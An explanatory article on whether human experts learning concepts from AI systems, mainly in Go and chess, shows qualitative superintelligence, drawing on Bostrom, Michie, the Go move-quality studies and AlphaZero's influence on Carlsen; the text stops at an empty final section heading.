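# Human experts learning new concepts from AI as a test of qualitative superiority

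## What the test asks and what a pass would show

An artificial intelligence (AI) system can outperform human experts by doing the same thinking faster, by having many copies work on a problem at once, or by having better ideas than any the experts have. In one test for better ideas, the system passes if top experts adopt a concept that originated in the system, can use the concept on new problems without the system, and could not have reached it alone.

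In 2016 the program AlphaGo, playing the board game Go against the champion Lee Sedol, chose a 37th move in the second game that surprised Lee and the commentators. In May 2026 an OpenAI language model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős had made in 1946 about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. AI outdid the experts both times, but neither event alone shows whether experts learned a concept from the AI, or how long they would have needed to find the same idea.

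### Speed, numbers and quality

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) distinguishes three forms that an intellect far beyond the human level could take. A speed superintelligence can do everything a human intellect can do, but faster by something like several orders of magnitude. A detailed software copy of a human brain, running a million times faster than the original, would do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose joint performance, across many very general domains, far exceeds that of any existing system. Firms and academic fields are collectives on a much smaller scale, and they do best on problems that people can split into parts, pursue in parallel and check separately.

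Bostrom defines a quality superintelligence as a system that is "at least as fast as a human mind and vastly qualitatively ...". He concedes that the notion is unclear, since nobody has met an intellect above the human range, so he compares people with other animals. Elephants probably have more raw computing power in their brains than people do, and human trainers have worked intensively with chimpanzees, yet neither animal has complex language or plans far ahead. A lack of speed or numbers does not fully explain the gap. A quality superintelligence would be at least as far above people in intelligence as people are above those animals. Bostrom expects that only such a system could solve some problems. The steps in solving them depend on one another so heavily that nobody can check each step separately, and the problems may require new kinds of understanding that are "too deep or too complicated"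 for present-day humans to discover or use effectively.

A win over experts does not show which of these advantages produced it. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov 3½ to 2½ in 1997. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) attributes the superhuman strength of early chess engines, which relied on human chess knowledge, to computing capacity, which let them examine orders of magnitude more variations than a player could. The paper lists two other possible sources of superhuman ability: new ways of reasoning over existing knowledge, and knowledge that people do not yet have.

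Even in principle, it is hard to separate qualitative superiority from the advantages of greater speed or more minds. A faster player makes better decisions under a fixed time limit, so an opponent cannot easily tell speed from intelligence. *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) concludes that a clear boundary between the two is "non-trivial" to find. Bostrom thinks that a collective whose members cooperate ever more closely could become a single, qualitatively superior mind. Anyone looking for a difference in quality therefore has to examine the player's ideas as well as the score.

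### Knowledge that only the machine has

Been Kim, a researcher at Google DeepMind, draws human knowledge (H) and machine knowledge (M) as two overlapping regions. The overlap, M∩H, is the knowledge both have, H−M is the knowledge only humans have, and M−H is machine-unique knowledge. Schut and colleagues, including Kim, criticize research on explaining AI systems for mostly keeping to the overlap. They focus on M−H, in which they include new connections between familiar concepts as well as entirely new concepts.

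The word "know" is used loosely here. Strictly, the regions stand for the internal representations that give rise to knowledge and abilities, but Schut and colleagues use the two senses interchangeably. They define a concept as a unit of knowledge that helps to solve a task and contains nothing irrelevant to it. For example, someone who has grasped the concept of a beak can use it to identify birds. In practice, then, a person or system shows that it has a concept by succeeding on cases it has not seen before.

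H also grows every year without help from machines. An idea can be in M−H because it is beyond human ability, or only because nobody had thought of it yet. The diagram shows who knows what at one moment, so finding an idea in M−H establishes that it is new to humans, but not how soon they would have thought of it themselves.

### Michie's criteria

Donald Michie, a British pioneer of AI, proposed in 1988 to judge learning machines partly by what they could teach. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, restates Michie's distinction between three kinds of learner. A weak learner improves its predictions by learning from data. A strong learner also expresses what it has learned in an explicit symbolic form, such as a rule that a person can read. An ultra-strong learner communicates its hypothesis to a person, who then performs measurably better than they could by studying the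 data alone. AlphaGo meets only the weak criterion, according to *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on machine learning in games.

The ultra-strong criterion makes understanding measurable. King credits the first demonstration, in 2018, to computer scientist Stephen Muggleton's group, which used a system that learns rules in the form of logic programs. Participants could not reliably work out a relational concept from examples, but they could apply the system's definition correctly to new cases. So some concepts are hard for people to find but easy for them to learn, and the test depends on such concepts existing.

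The test has to measure what people learn, because an explanation can look good without teaching them. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025) compared people who tried to learn a strategy on their own, from a language-model pipeline's explanations, or from short explanations by experts. The language models' explanations were not enough to teach the strategy, and there was a systematic gap between the explanations' scores on quality metrics and what people learned from them.

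Michie also wanted software to find concepts that experts could not work out and teach them to people. *Semi-Automatic Methods of Knowledge Enhancement* (Michie and Hayes-Michie, 1988), a report for the US Army, described "ultra-complex domains", in which experts have no effective concepts and cannot construct any. The researchers worked on chess endgames, where a computer can calculate the right answer for every position, but the resulting databases contained no concepts that a grandmaster could learn. The endgame scholar A. J. Roycroft studied the ending of king and two bishops against king and knight, for which a complete database existed, and achieved only partial mastery. The researchers then moved on to king and two bishops against king and queen, which has about a hundred million positions. They sent thirteen grandmasters one of the longest winning lines and asked them to divide it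 into phases. Three replied, and all three asked the researchers not to use their comments publicly.

Michie's criterion is less demanding than the test for better ideas. The pupil need not be an expert, and only has to do better than they would by studying the data alone. A machine that taught a rule from an old textbook would meet the criterion if the pupil did not already know the rule.

### Four questions for each case

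Any particular case of a machine outdoing experts raises four questions:

- Did the idea originate in the machine?
- Did experts acquire it, so that they can use it correctly in new situations without the machine's help?
- Did experts adopt it in their own work?
- Was it reachable without the machine, and if so, how soon?

It is hard to establish where an idea came from. King warns that an idea is not new merely because the evaluator has never seen it, and recommends searching papers, patents, databases and any other sources the system could have drawn on. A combination of known facts can still count as new if nobody had thought of it before. Evaluators also need a record of the prompts, intermediate outputs and human interventions, because otherwise a machine's discovery may look the same as a human discovery that a machine reworded.

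Learning a concept differs from imitation, in which an expert reproduces a particular output, such as a piece of code, but cannot extend it. For example, a player who copies a program's opening but does not know how to continue when the opponent deviates is imitating. King's "strongest test" is whether scientists taught by an AI can solve problems, predict observations or design experiments that were beyond them before.

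Adoption is the easiest of these to observe, since games, papers and software leave public records, but it is also the easiest to overinterpret. Experts may adopt an idea that they would have found within a year anyway, or adopt it only by imitation. Reachability depends on what would have happened without the AI, so the evidence for it is indirect, such as how long a problem had stood open. King uses the same counterfactual in rules for scientific credit, under which an AI deserves substantive credit if, among other things, the discovery would probably not have occurred without its contribution.

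A pass on all four counts is evidence about one idea in one field. Bostrom defines superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds humans in virtually all domains of interest, but a program that can only play chess could pass with a chess concept.

### Ideas too hard to learn, and ideas that only took time

Some ideas may be too hard for any human to learn, and these fail the test even though they may be the most superior of all. Chimpanzees cannot learn calculus, so a test that looked for human superiority in the concepts chimpanzees had adopted would not detect it. Bostrom's phrase about understanding that humans cannot "discover or use effectively" covers both ideas that people cannot discover and ideas that they cannot use. Only ideas that people could not discover but can use can pass the test.

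Teaching an idea of the wrong difficulty can harm performance. Lun Ai and colleagues (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, gave people machine-learned theories of simple two-person games. People played significantly better than with self-study when the theories fitted a "cognitive window", roughly the range of complexity that learners can absorb. Those who received theories outside the window played significantly worse than people who had no help.

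A failure to learn is ambiguous. The machine may have had no new idea, the idea may have been too hard for the pupils, or the teaching may have been poor. Schut and colleagues chose grandmasters as pupils because new chess concepts might lie in their "zone of proximal development", the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's term for what a learner can do only with guidance. In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) suggest improving the teacher by having a language model hold a long conversation with the learner, infer what the learner knows and adapt its explanations. They accept that much of the model's knowledge may still be beyond any one person's capacity, and that it would then be difficult to validate directly.

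The opposite error is to attribute a result to quality when speed or numbers produced it. Suppose a thousand copies of a program, each no faster or cleverer than a good researcher, work for a hundred hours. Together they put in 100,000 hours, or about fifty working years at 2,000 hours a year. They may well produce an idea that experts find new, learn and adopt. But fifty person-years of ordinary research might have produced the same idea, and in that case the copies' advantage would be their number. Bostrom imagines a planet with Earth's technology and a million times its population, where ideas would appear very quickly even if no one there were cleverer than people here.

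The claim that experts "could not have reached" an idea therefore needs to specify how much time and effort they would have had. Without that limit the claim is almost meaningless, because a person with enough paper and time could carry out every step of any computer program by hand. Bostrom accordingly describes the problems reserved for quality superintelligence as beyond the reach of the other forms "for all practical purposes". An idea is weak evidence of quality if a few specialists would have found it within months, and much stronger evidence if a whole field had missed it through thousands of person-years of trying, though even then a larger or luckier effort might have found it.

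### Language models, machine-checked proofs, self-play and tree search

How hard the four questions are to answer depends on how the system learned. A language model is a neural network, a program with a very large number of adjustable numerical settings. Its developers first train it to predict text, most of it written by humans, and usually train it further on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming. Since the model has processed much of the published record, an idea in its output may come from a forgotten paper, so it is hard to prove where the idea came from.

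In mathematics, a small program can also check the result if a person or an AI writes the proof in a formal language such as Lean, in which each step must follow by fixed rules from axioms or earlier results. A successful check shows that the theorem is true, as long as the formal statement matches the intended one, but it does not make anyone understand the proof. To understand an AI-found proof, mathematicians rewrite it until they see why it works, a process known as digestion. Evidence that they have learned a concept has to come from this process. A construction, meaning an explicit mathematical object that settles or improves a bound, may be correct and useful without containing a reusable technique.

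Game programs raise the opposite difficulty. AlphaZero, a successor of AlphaGo, started from the rules and learned by playing against itself, without human games. Given a position, its neural network outputs a probability for each legal move and an estimate of who will win. Before each move, the program searches a tree of promising moves and replies. It evaluates the resulting positions and passes those evaluations back up the tree, so that more of the search goes to moves that look good. It then plays a move that the search favored. Training adjusts the network to better predict which moves the search favors and who wins, and the cycle repeats.

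AlphaZero learned through self-play without human games, so a strategy it found may match a human one but cannot be a copy of it. This makes the strategy's origin comparatively easy to establish. AlphaGo, by contrast, trained on records of human games before it improved through self-play. AlphaZero's search makes it harder to separate quality from speed, because the program's strength depends partly on how well its network judges a position and partly on how many positions it examines.

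## The record of professional Go before and after 2016

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and the player who controls more of the board wins. In March 2016 AlphaGo, built by Google DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol by four games to one.

In the second game, AlphaGo played move 37 on the fifth line from the edge, diagonally next to a white stone. Players had traditionally avoided such a move so early in a game because it lets the opponent take secure territory along the side. One of AlphaGo's neural networks, trained on human games to predict human moves, estimated the chance that a human would choose this one at about one in 10,000. AlphaGo chose it because its search rated the resulting positions highly. The estimate shows how unusual the move was among humans, but not whether players could have found it or whether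 they understood it afterwards.

Players reported that they saw the game differently. According to Scientific American's *AI's Victories in Go Inspire Better Human Game Playing*, the European champion Fan Hui, who had lost five games to AlphaGo in private, said that the matches made him see Go "completely differently", and his world ranking rose. DeepMind's *Innovations of AlphaGo* (2017) described players of all levels as re-evaluating centuries of inherited knowledge. Researchers can check such reports against Go archives, which hold the complete moves of major games going back decades. Professionals are not allowed to consult a program during a game, so better moves in the archive come from the players themselves.

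### Grading 5.8 million moves

Shin, Kim and colleagues, in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (2023), graded 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021, looking at the first 60 moves of each game. Their judge was KataGo, an open-source program far stronger than any human. In each position KataGo picked its own best move. It then estimated two win rates, meaning the player's chances of winning after KataGo's move and after the move that the professional actually made. The Decision Quality Index (DQI) of the professional's move is

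DQI = 100 − (win rate after KataGo's move − win rate after the human's move).

If KataGo gives its own move a win rate of 54% and the professional's move 51%, the DQI is 100 − (54 − 51) = 97. A move that matches KataGo's choice scores 100.

A second measure, the Novelty Index, shows how early a game departs from all previous games in the archive. The researchers found the first move that made each game's sequence of moves new and subtracted that move's number from 60, so earlier departures score higher. A game that departs at move 10 scores 50.

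Decision quality hardly changed from 1950 to 2016, although the researchers had expected it to improve. It rose sharply after 2016 and 2017, the years of AlphaGo's victories and the first strong public programs. Novelty had been slowly falling, because each new game adds sequences that no longer count as new, but it also jumped after those two years.

To connect the two trends, Shin and colleagues ran a regression on all the moves, adjusting for the player and the move's place in the game. Before AI, novel moves were on average 0.608 points of win rate worse than other moves. After AI, other moves improved by 0.598 points and novel moves improved by 0.515 points more than that, which narrowed the gap to 0.093 points.

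| Estimated quality, relative to an ordinary move before AI | Before AI | After AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary moves | 0 | +0.598 | +0.598 |
| Novel moves | −0.608 | +0.505 | +1.113 |

Professionals thus became much better at choosing novel moves, though a novel move was still slightly weaker than an average one. Novelty directly explains little of the overall improvement. Each game has only one novel move by this definition, about one in 60 of the moves graded, so the extra 0.515 points add less than 0.01 to an average improvement of about 0.6. This calculation does not account for the possibility that a good novel move leads to positions that are easier to play well. Shin and colleagues leave open whether AI raised quality by raising novelty.

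### Who improved

Choi, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, graded the first 30 moves of 24,973 games from 2015 through 2019, a total of 749,190 moves by 1,241 professionals. They divided the games at February 2017, when an update to Leela gave the public its first Go program stronger than the best humans. They graded the moves with a later program, Leela Zero.

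Before the release, a professional's move was on average 2.47 points of win rate below the program's best move. Afterwards the gap shrank by 0.756 points, or about 30%. Move quality had already been rising before 2017, but only by about 0.007 points a quarter, and the quarterly gain was 0.116 points larger after the release. Most of the improvement came from players making fewer serious errors (moves that lowered their win rate by at least ten points) and from their worst mistakes becoming smaller.

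Players under 27 improved by 0.20 to 0.27 points more than older players. Professionals at all skill levels benefited, and the less skilled gained more at the margin. The top players' gains matter most for testing whether humans learned new ideas from AI, because those players had no stronger human to learn from. Lower-ranked professionals may have learned from a program what the top players already knew.

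Players learned from the programs without getting any explanations. At any point in a game, the screen shows several candidate moves with the win rate of each, and if the player tries one, it shows the best replies. Shin Jin-seo, a South Korean professional who was the world's top-ranked player in 2020, said in 2019 that understanding these win rates had become his new way of learning.

After Leela's release, professionals' moves matched Leela Zero's first choice more often, which Choi and colleagues treat as confirmation that the players had learned from AI. Younger players' lead over older ones was also largest for matches with the first choice, at 3.1 percentage points, compared with 1.8 points for matches with any of the top five. The same pattern would appear if players had memorized the program's top moves without knowing why they were good.

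### Memorization or understanding

Shin and colleagues ran five tests of whether players had only memorized AI moves, three on the quality of moves and two on their novelty.

About 40% of the human moves in the researchers' data matched KataGo's choice. The researchers removed these and found that the other 60% also improved after 2016, by a similar amount. Nobody could have produced those moves by copying KataGo's first choice. Players could still have copied something close to it, because the programs list several good moves, and different programs and versions prefer different ones. A move a player memorized from Leela Zero might count as original when the researchers used KataGo to classify it.

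Decision quality rose after 2016 in moves 21 to 50 as well as in the first 20. By move 21, 99% of games no longer matched any recorded sequence, so a professional could hardly have memorized the best reply to the whole-board position. The improvement in these later moves is therefore stronger evidence of understanding, but a new whole-board position can still contain familiar parts. Go players memorize many standard corner sequences, called joseki, which remain useful when the rest of the board is new.

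Another test examined a player's reply immediately after the opponent first departed from KataGo's preferred moves. If players had memorized only the ideal sequence, it should not have helped them here, but their replies improved too. Since the programs show the best reply to any move, players could have prepared for the common departures, but it is much harder to see how they could have prepared for all of them.

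The researchers repeated the first test for novelty and found that, after AlphaGo, games also departed from previously recorded play earlier when the novel move differed from KataGo's choice. They then had an AI program play against itself and added 600,000 of its moves to the archive as though they predated AlphaGo, so that a human move copied from these games would no longer count as new. The rise in novelty hardly changed. The simulated games were only a sample of what a professional might see in years of private study, so some copied moves probably still counted as human inventions.

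The five tests make it unlikely that copying explains the whole improvement, but they cannot identify what the players learned, because game records contain their moves and not their reasons. Schut and colleagues could test for particular ideas in chess because they had extracted the concepts from AlphaZero before teaching them. Randomized experiments can also separate learning a strategy from copying moves. The Go archive contains far more games by far more professionals than any experiment, but researchers did not control what those players were taught.

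### An AI judge, no control group and blind spots

Both studies are partly circular. Professionals train with programs that learned by self-play, and researchers then grade the professionals with programs of the same kind. If the programs shared a mistaken preference, players who adopted it would get higher scores even if their play had not improved.

A program's win rate also estimates what would happen if both sides continued at roughly the program's own level, so it can be far off for human players. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo played three games against KataGo with a two-stone handicap, which put two of his stones on the board before KataGo's first move. The Hong Kong newspaper 信報財經新聞, in *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026), reported that he began the deciding game 18.5 points ahead, with a 99% chance of winning. But in an interview that August, the American Go teacher Nate Morse told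 the game designer Frank Lantz that professionals lose about 90% of their casual games against the Chinese program FineArt with the same handicap. A gain of half a percentage point in win rate therefore means that a professional's play has moved closer to the program's, and the professional's real chances of winning may have changed by more or less than that.

Still, the program that grades the moves is much stronger than the players. Beheim (2025), in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, notes that no human has exceeded 3,900 on the Elo scale, a rating system based on game results, while DeepMind reported 5,185 for AlphaGo Zero. Under the standard Elo formula, a player rated 1,285 points lower would win about one game in 1,600. Choi and colleagues also found that improvements in graded move quality eventually led to winning the game, so the grades are related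 to success against human opponents.

Handicap matches measure strength by the score, so they need no AI to grade the moves. In 2026, Shin Jin-seo lost his first handicap game against KataGo, then won the second by 4.5 points and the third by 11.5. Lee in 2016 and the Chinese champion Ke Jie in 2017 had played AlphaGo without a handicap, and lost 1–4 and 0–3. The matches are too different to show how much professionals improved between them. The conditions in 2026 also favored Shin. According to the Chinese newspaper 羊城晚报 (*韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！*, 2026), he had five hours per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not calculate during his turns. Morse thought that KataGo had also played less aggressively than its handicap settings allow.

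Neither study has a control group of professionals without access to AI. Shin and colleagues compare the years before and after 2016, so anything else that changed professional Go at the same time could have contributed. A coincidence is unlikely, because the preceding 66 years were flat even though online play arrived in the early 1990s. Choi and colleagues compare younger players with older ones, reasoning that younger players took up the programs more readily. The two groups had followed similar trends before 2017. Some older players used the programs too, so the comparison probably understates the effect.

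Go programs also have weaknesses. In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to beat KataGo. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although it played Go badly and lost to human amateurs. Its most effective trick was to steer the game into a position where a large ring of KataGo's stones was in danger of capture, which KataGo did not detect until too late. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur who worked on the research, learned the trick and won 14 of 15 games against KataGo in 2023 without a computer's help. Pelrine had thus learned an idea that a program found, but the idea exploits a defect in certain programs and is of little use against people.

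Morse described more ordinary errors in KataGo, mostly in very complicated fights over whether a group of stones can survive. Volunteers collect such positions so that the developers can train KataGo on them. These weaknesses probably distort the two studies only slightly, because both grade the opening and these fights usually develop later. Still, a program's preferred move can be wrong, and players who trust it will sometimes adopt a mistake.

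### Openings in a longer history

The changes since 2016 look smaller when compared with four centuries of Go. Beheim sorted the openings of 118,348 games between humans from 1600 to 2024 into families by their first two moves. There are 16,902 possible pairs of first moves, allowing for the symmetry of the board. Players in the archive had used only 256 of them, and eight of those account for 90% of the games.

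To measure diversity, Beheim calculated the number of equally popular openings that would be as varied as the openings actually played:

D = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the share of games that begin with opening i. If everyone played the same opening, D would be 1. For the whole archive it is about 11. It reached almost 26 at one point in the period from 1868 to 1945, when young Japanese professionals were experimenting with radically new openings. It fell to low points in 1996 and 2012, before any program could beat a professional on even terms.

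Diversity increased moderately when superhuman programs arrived. The mix of openings changed abruptly in 2018, but the yearly rate of change soon returned to its level before AlphaGo. Beheim also mapped the first 50 moves of sampled games by similarity and found no new clusters after 2016. The major families of openings have stayed much the same since the mid-twentieth century. Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries*, cite Beheim's work for the point that shifts in Go openings seem less "alien" in historical context.

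These findings are compatible with the rise in novelty that Shin and colleagues measured. A game can stay within an old family of openings and still depart from previously recorded games at move 8 because a program has suggested a better continuation. Beheim accepts that AI has changed and improved many standard sequences. The first two moves are also too coarse a measure to capture an idea like move 37.

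AlphaGo Zero learned without human games, yet Beheim found that modern programs and professionals favor largely the same families of openings. Human players had therefore found on their own much of what self-play later found, though it took them centuries. Beheim suggests that AlphaGo's play would have been revolutionary to the players of 1916, but not necessarily to those of 2016. This argument does not extend to the improved continuations, because the archive does not show how soon humans would have discovered them.

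Professional style may also be converging. *The dual edges of AI* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2025), a study of professional matches from 2003 to 2021, reports that AI advanced knowledge while reducing diversity. Beheim found that one popular family of openings branched into many continuations during the years of online play, then lost some of that variety after 2016. Overall diversity was lowest in 2012, so AI cannot be the only cause. Beheim links the longer decline to the players' social network, in which a few very large communities have replaced many small ones.

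Professionals may converge on a program's moves without understanding them. They have dropped moves on a famous player's word before. In 1996 Go Seigen, one of the strongest players of the twentieth century, criticized an eighth move that had become popular and had a respectable win rate, and it vanished from professional play shortly afterwards. A program with a superhuman record has at least as much authority.

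### What professionals took from the programs

Shin Jin-seo's first win over KataGo, in the second game of their match, relied on memorized AI analysis. He chose a long, complicated joseki called 芈氏飞刀 ("Mi's flying dagger") in Chinese, which fills a large part of the board. According to 羊城晚报, he planned to leave KataGo less space in which to overcome the handicap. KataGo evaluated the corner as a difficult fight in which a human was likely to go wrong. According to Morse, Shin played it perfectly because he had memorized the answers from KataGo. He was imitating KataGo, but he used the imitation strategically. The South Korean newspaper 서울신문 reported in *AI 바둑神 꺾은 ‘인간승리’…신진서, 카타고 상대 극적인 역전승* (2026) that he avoided fights and built territory in the third game.

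According to Morse, many players copied the programs' new patterns, as they had expected to. They also learned something more general from the programs, which is that they can break off any standard sequence partway through if a move elsewhere on the board is worth more. A player can combine parts of several sequences, or play them in an unusual order, so that the opponent's standard replies no longer fit together.

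This lesson is the best candidate for a concept in the Go evidence, since a player who has grasped it can apply it to positions that no program has analyzed. It is not entirely new, because Go players have long had a word, *tenuki*, for ignoring the local situation and playing elsewhere. The programs changed how often and how early players consider doing so, which is closer to a new connection between familiar concepts than to a new concept. Morse's account is also one teacher's description and does not test whether professionals now make these decisions correctly.

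According to Morse, the programs' greatest advantage is their judgment of whole-board positions, which professionals have not learned to match. He thought that Shin Jin-seo calculated sequences of moves better than KataGo in all three games, but then had to choose between completely different positions that would win by seven, eight or nine points. Morse considered it "not humanly possible" to judge all such positions correctly. KataGo's neural network estimates the score from the whole board, and players can look up that estimate when they study, but it gives them no rule to apply during a game.

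## How neural engines changed elite chess

Go professionals had no program stronger than themselves until 2016, but according to *Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, 2024), the best chess programs for ordinary PCs, called engines, had overtaken every human by the mid-2000s. When AlphaZero appeared in December 2017, chess players had already spent about a decade learning from engines that won mainly by calculating. Chess is therefore a good test of whether an engine that learned by self-play had anything more to teach them.

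### Calculation and learned judgment

An engine combines a search, which plays out possible moves and replies, with an evaluation function, which estimates how good each resulting position is. Older engines relied on huge searches; Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second. Until 2020, the evaluation function of Stockfish, the leading free engine, was a hand-designed weighted sum. It scored material (the pieces each side has left), the mobility of those pieces, king safety and hundreds of finer details. Stockfish then gave the whole position the score of the best line it had found.

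AlphaZero learned its evaluation in nine hours, from 44 million games against itself. Sadler and Regan (2019) explain in *Game Changer* that it evaluates a position by averaging over the lines it has examined, giving more weight to those it has examined most. It can therefore favor a position with many promising continuations before it has found a concrete win. In one example from a game against Stockfish, the network initially gave a bishop move a probability of about 30% and a pawn advance about 10%. After 64 steps of search, the expected score was 60% for the bishop move and 87% for the pawn advance, so the search corrected the network's initial preference.

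*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) notes that neural engines such as AlphaZero reach superhuman strength while evaluating far fewer positions than older engines, though still many more than a person would consider. More of their strength must therefore come from judgment, and a player might learn new ideas from it.

The DeepMind engineer Matthew Lai told Sadler and Regan that older engines apply a feature such as mobility almost everywhere, so programmers have to give it a small weight to limit the harm in positions where it does not matter. A neural network, he explained, can learn where mobility matters and count it heavily there. *How AlphaZero Learns Chess*, an article on chess.com, reports that AlphaZero's evaluation of material first came to resemble Stockfish's during training and then moved away from it.

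### From ten games to every laptop

AlphaZero beat Stockfish in a 100-game match with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses, but DeepMind never released the program. Players had only its games, ten published in December 2017 and about 200 more a year later. In *When Magnus met AlphaZero* (2019), Peter Heine Nielsen, who led the analysis team of then world champion Magnus Carlsen, recalls that players marveled at the ten games but kept preparing with Stockfish because they had no alternative.

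In 2018 volunteers launched Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine based on AlphaZero's published method. Stockfish 12, released in September 2020, kept its fast search and added a neural network for evaluation. *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes* (Ben-Moshe and Genesove, 2026) puts the improvement at roughly 130 Elo points in games between engines. Stockfish runs on an ordinary laptop, and the large chess websites adopted the new version within months.

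Ben-Moshe and Genesove also describe how players came to trust engines more. Players had sometimes doubted the older engines' evaluations, particularly in closed positions, where plans unfold slowly. After the neural version appeared, they could treat the recommended move as the best one and work on understanding it. This trust makes it easier both to learn from an engine and to copy it. The strongest players also had more computing power. *Diversifying AI* (2023) quotes the grandmaster Anish Giri as saying that they use cloud engines and not "the free stuff available online".

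### The ideas in *Game Changer*

AlphaZero could not explain its moves, so people had to work out its ideas from its games. Matthew Sadler, a grandmaster, and Natasha Regan had access to unpublished games and asked the developers to run experiments to test their explanations. They presented their book about AlphaZero in January 2019 at a tournament in Wijk aan Zee, in the Netherlands, where many of the world's best players had gathered.

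They write that much of AlphaZero's play matches two centuries of human wisdom, and Google DeepMind (2018) reported that AlphaZero had discovered common openings, king safety and pawn structure for itself. According to Lai, AlphaZero often dropped well-known opening lines later in its training because it had found ways to refute them.

Some of AlphaZero's habits departed from human practice. It often gave up pawns, or even pieces, for a long-term advantage. It also often pushed a rook's pawn, one of the two pawns at the edges of the board, up to the opposing king. Most players protect the king by castling, which puts it near a corner behind a row of pawns, and the advancing pawn takes away the king's escape squares.

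AlphaZero also treated the safety of its own king differently. Sadler and Regan's statistics suggest that it gave more weight than traditional engines did to the number of squares a king can move to. A king behind an intact row of pawns looks safe but may have almost nowhere to move, while a king in the open can have several free squares.

### The rook's pawn in the Grünfeld Defence

In the Grünfeld Defence, Black lets White build a strong pawn center and then attacks it, chiefly with a bishop on g7 that also guards Black's castled king on g8. If White pushes the pawn on the h-file (the edge column beside that king) to h6, the bishop may have to retreat to the corner square h8, where it blocks the king. The games below, all from Nielsen or from Sadler and Regan, show White using this pawn advance before and after AlphaZero.

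| Game | Date | White's h-pawn | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsen–Ivanchuk, Morelia/Linares | 2007 | h4 and h5 on moves 15–16 | White won |
| Georgiev–Bukavshin, Aix-les-Bains | 2011 | h4 and h5 on moves 15–16 | White gained a clear advantage |
| AlphaZero test game for *Game Changer* | Before 2019 | h4, h5 and h6 on moves 17–19 | White won |
| Carlsen–Grischuk, Stavanger | June 2019 | h4 on move 18 | White won |
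| Carlsen–Mamedyarov, Stavanger | June 2019 | h4, h5 and h6 on moves 13–15 | Draw |

Carlsen beat Vasily Ivanchuk as a teenager, ten years before AlphaZero became publicly known, in a game that Sadler and Regan print as a historical parallel. The Canadian player Joshua Doknjas writes in *How the AI Revolution Impacted Chess* (2022) that the pawn advance is "not at all new" but that neural engines value it much more highly than earlier engines did. He dates the sharp rise of a new approach against the Grünfeld to 2019, when top players were using neural engines widely. He gives no game counts, so the size of the rise is uncertain.

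AlphaZero advanced its h-pawn against the king in a wider range of positions than players had. In its test game the two sides had exchanged queens by move 13, and AlphaZero still pushed the pawn to h6. Players usually think of a pawn advance against the king as preparation for a mating attack, which is much harder without queens. Nielsen called the game a model of how to cramp the king even after queens are exchanged. In Stavanger, Carlsen gave up a pawn against Mamedyarov before starting the advance. Nielsen judged Mamedyarov strategically lost even though Carlsen had no immediate threat, but Mamedyarov held the draw.

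The idea took time to spread. In April 2019, two months before Stavanger, Mamedyarov had Black against Carlsen in Shamkir and could have pushed his pawn to h3. He chose a traditional plan instead, and neither the commentators nor the players at the press conference mentioned the advance. Stockfish at first rejected the move, then rated the position as equal. Nielsen was only reconstructing what AlphaZero would have played, but the example suggests that three months after *Game Changer* came out, the advance was still not an automatic choice even for elite players.

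Human players thus had the plan before the machine, but they apparently lacked an accurate sense of its value, and the older engines may have held them back by undervaluing it. Engines had misjudged a human idea before. In 2000 Vladimir Kramnik used the Berlin Defence, a solid opening for Black, in his world championship match against Garry Kasparov. According to *Reimagining Chess with AlphaZero*, engines of the time rated its typical endgame about one pawn better for White, while modern engines rate most of the resulting positions as equal. AlphaZero strongly prefers the Berlin.

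### What Carlsen did with the ideas

At a press conference in June 2019, Carlsen said he had become "a very different player in terms of style". He credited AlphaZero and the Russian grandmaster Daniil Dubov. Nielsen's account of that year includes both copied moves and moves that look like applications of a principle.

Carlsen copied AlphaZero most clearly in a deciding blitz game against Wesley So. On move 10, playing Black, he sacrificed a pawn with a move that AlphaZero had found in a training game. He had won the same line as White against Li Chao in 2015, when Black usually moved a knight at that point. Later in 2019 he took an idea for the Anti-Moscow Gambit opening from one of AlphaZero's games with Stockfish. He had to understand the resulting positions well enough to play them, but he did not need to understand the underlying concept to find the moves.

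Carlsen's game against Levon Aronian in Zagreb in 2019 is better evidence. In a position where White had always castled kingside, Carlsen castled queenside, where few pawns sheltered his king. His king had four free squares and Black's had two. A few months later he castled into the open in a similar way against Fabiano Caruana, and his king had four free squares to Caruana's one. Nielsen links both decisions to the point about king mobility in *Game Changer*. He does not say that AlphaZero recommended either move, only that it "might approve" of the first.

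If Carlsen worked out these moves from the principle, he had acquired a concept. But he played them early, on moves 15 and 11, and his team may have prepared them with an engine. Nielsen, who headed that team, does not say how Carlsen found them. Nielsen thought Carlsen could have gone further in the drawn game against Aronian by pushing his h-pawn to h6, and he would not claim that the unusual castling was better than the traditional plan.

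Access to the engines did not guarantee that a player would learn from them. *AI-powered mechanisms as judges* (2022) cites an expert player who said that he had learned a huge amount from neural engines, while some of his rivals had used them wrongly and gained little.

### Style and strength

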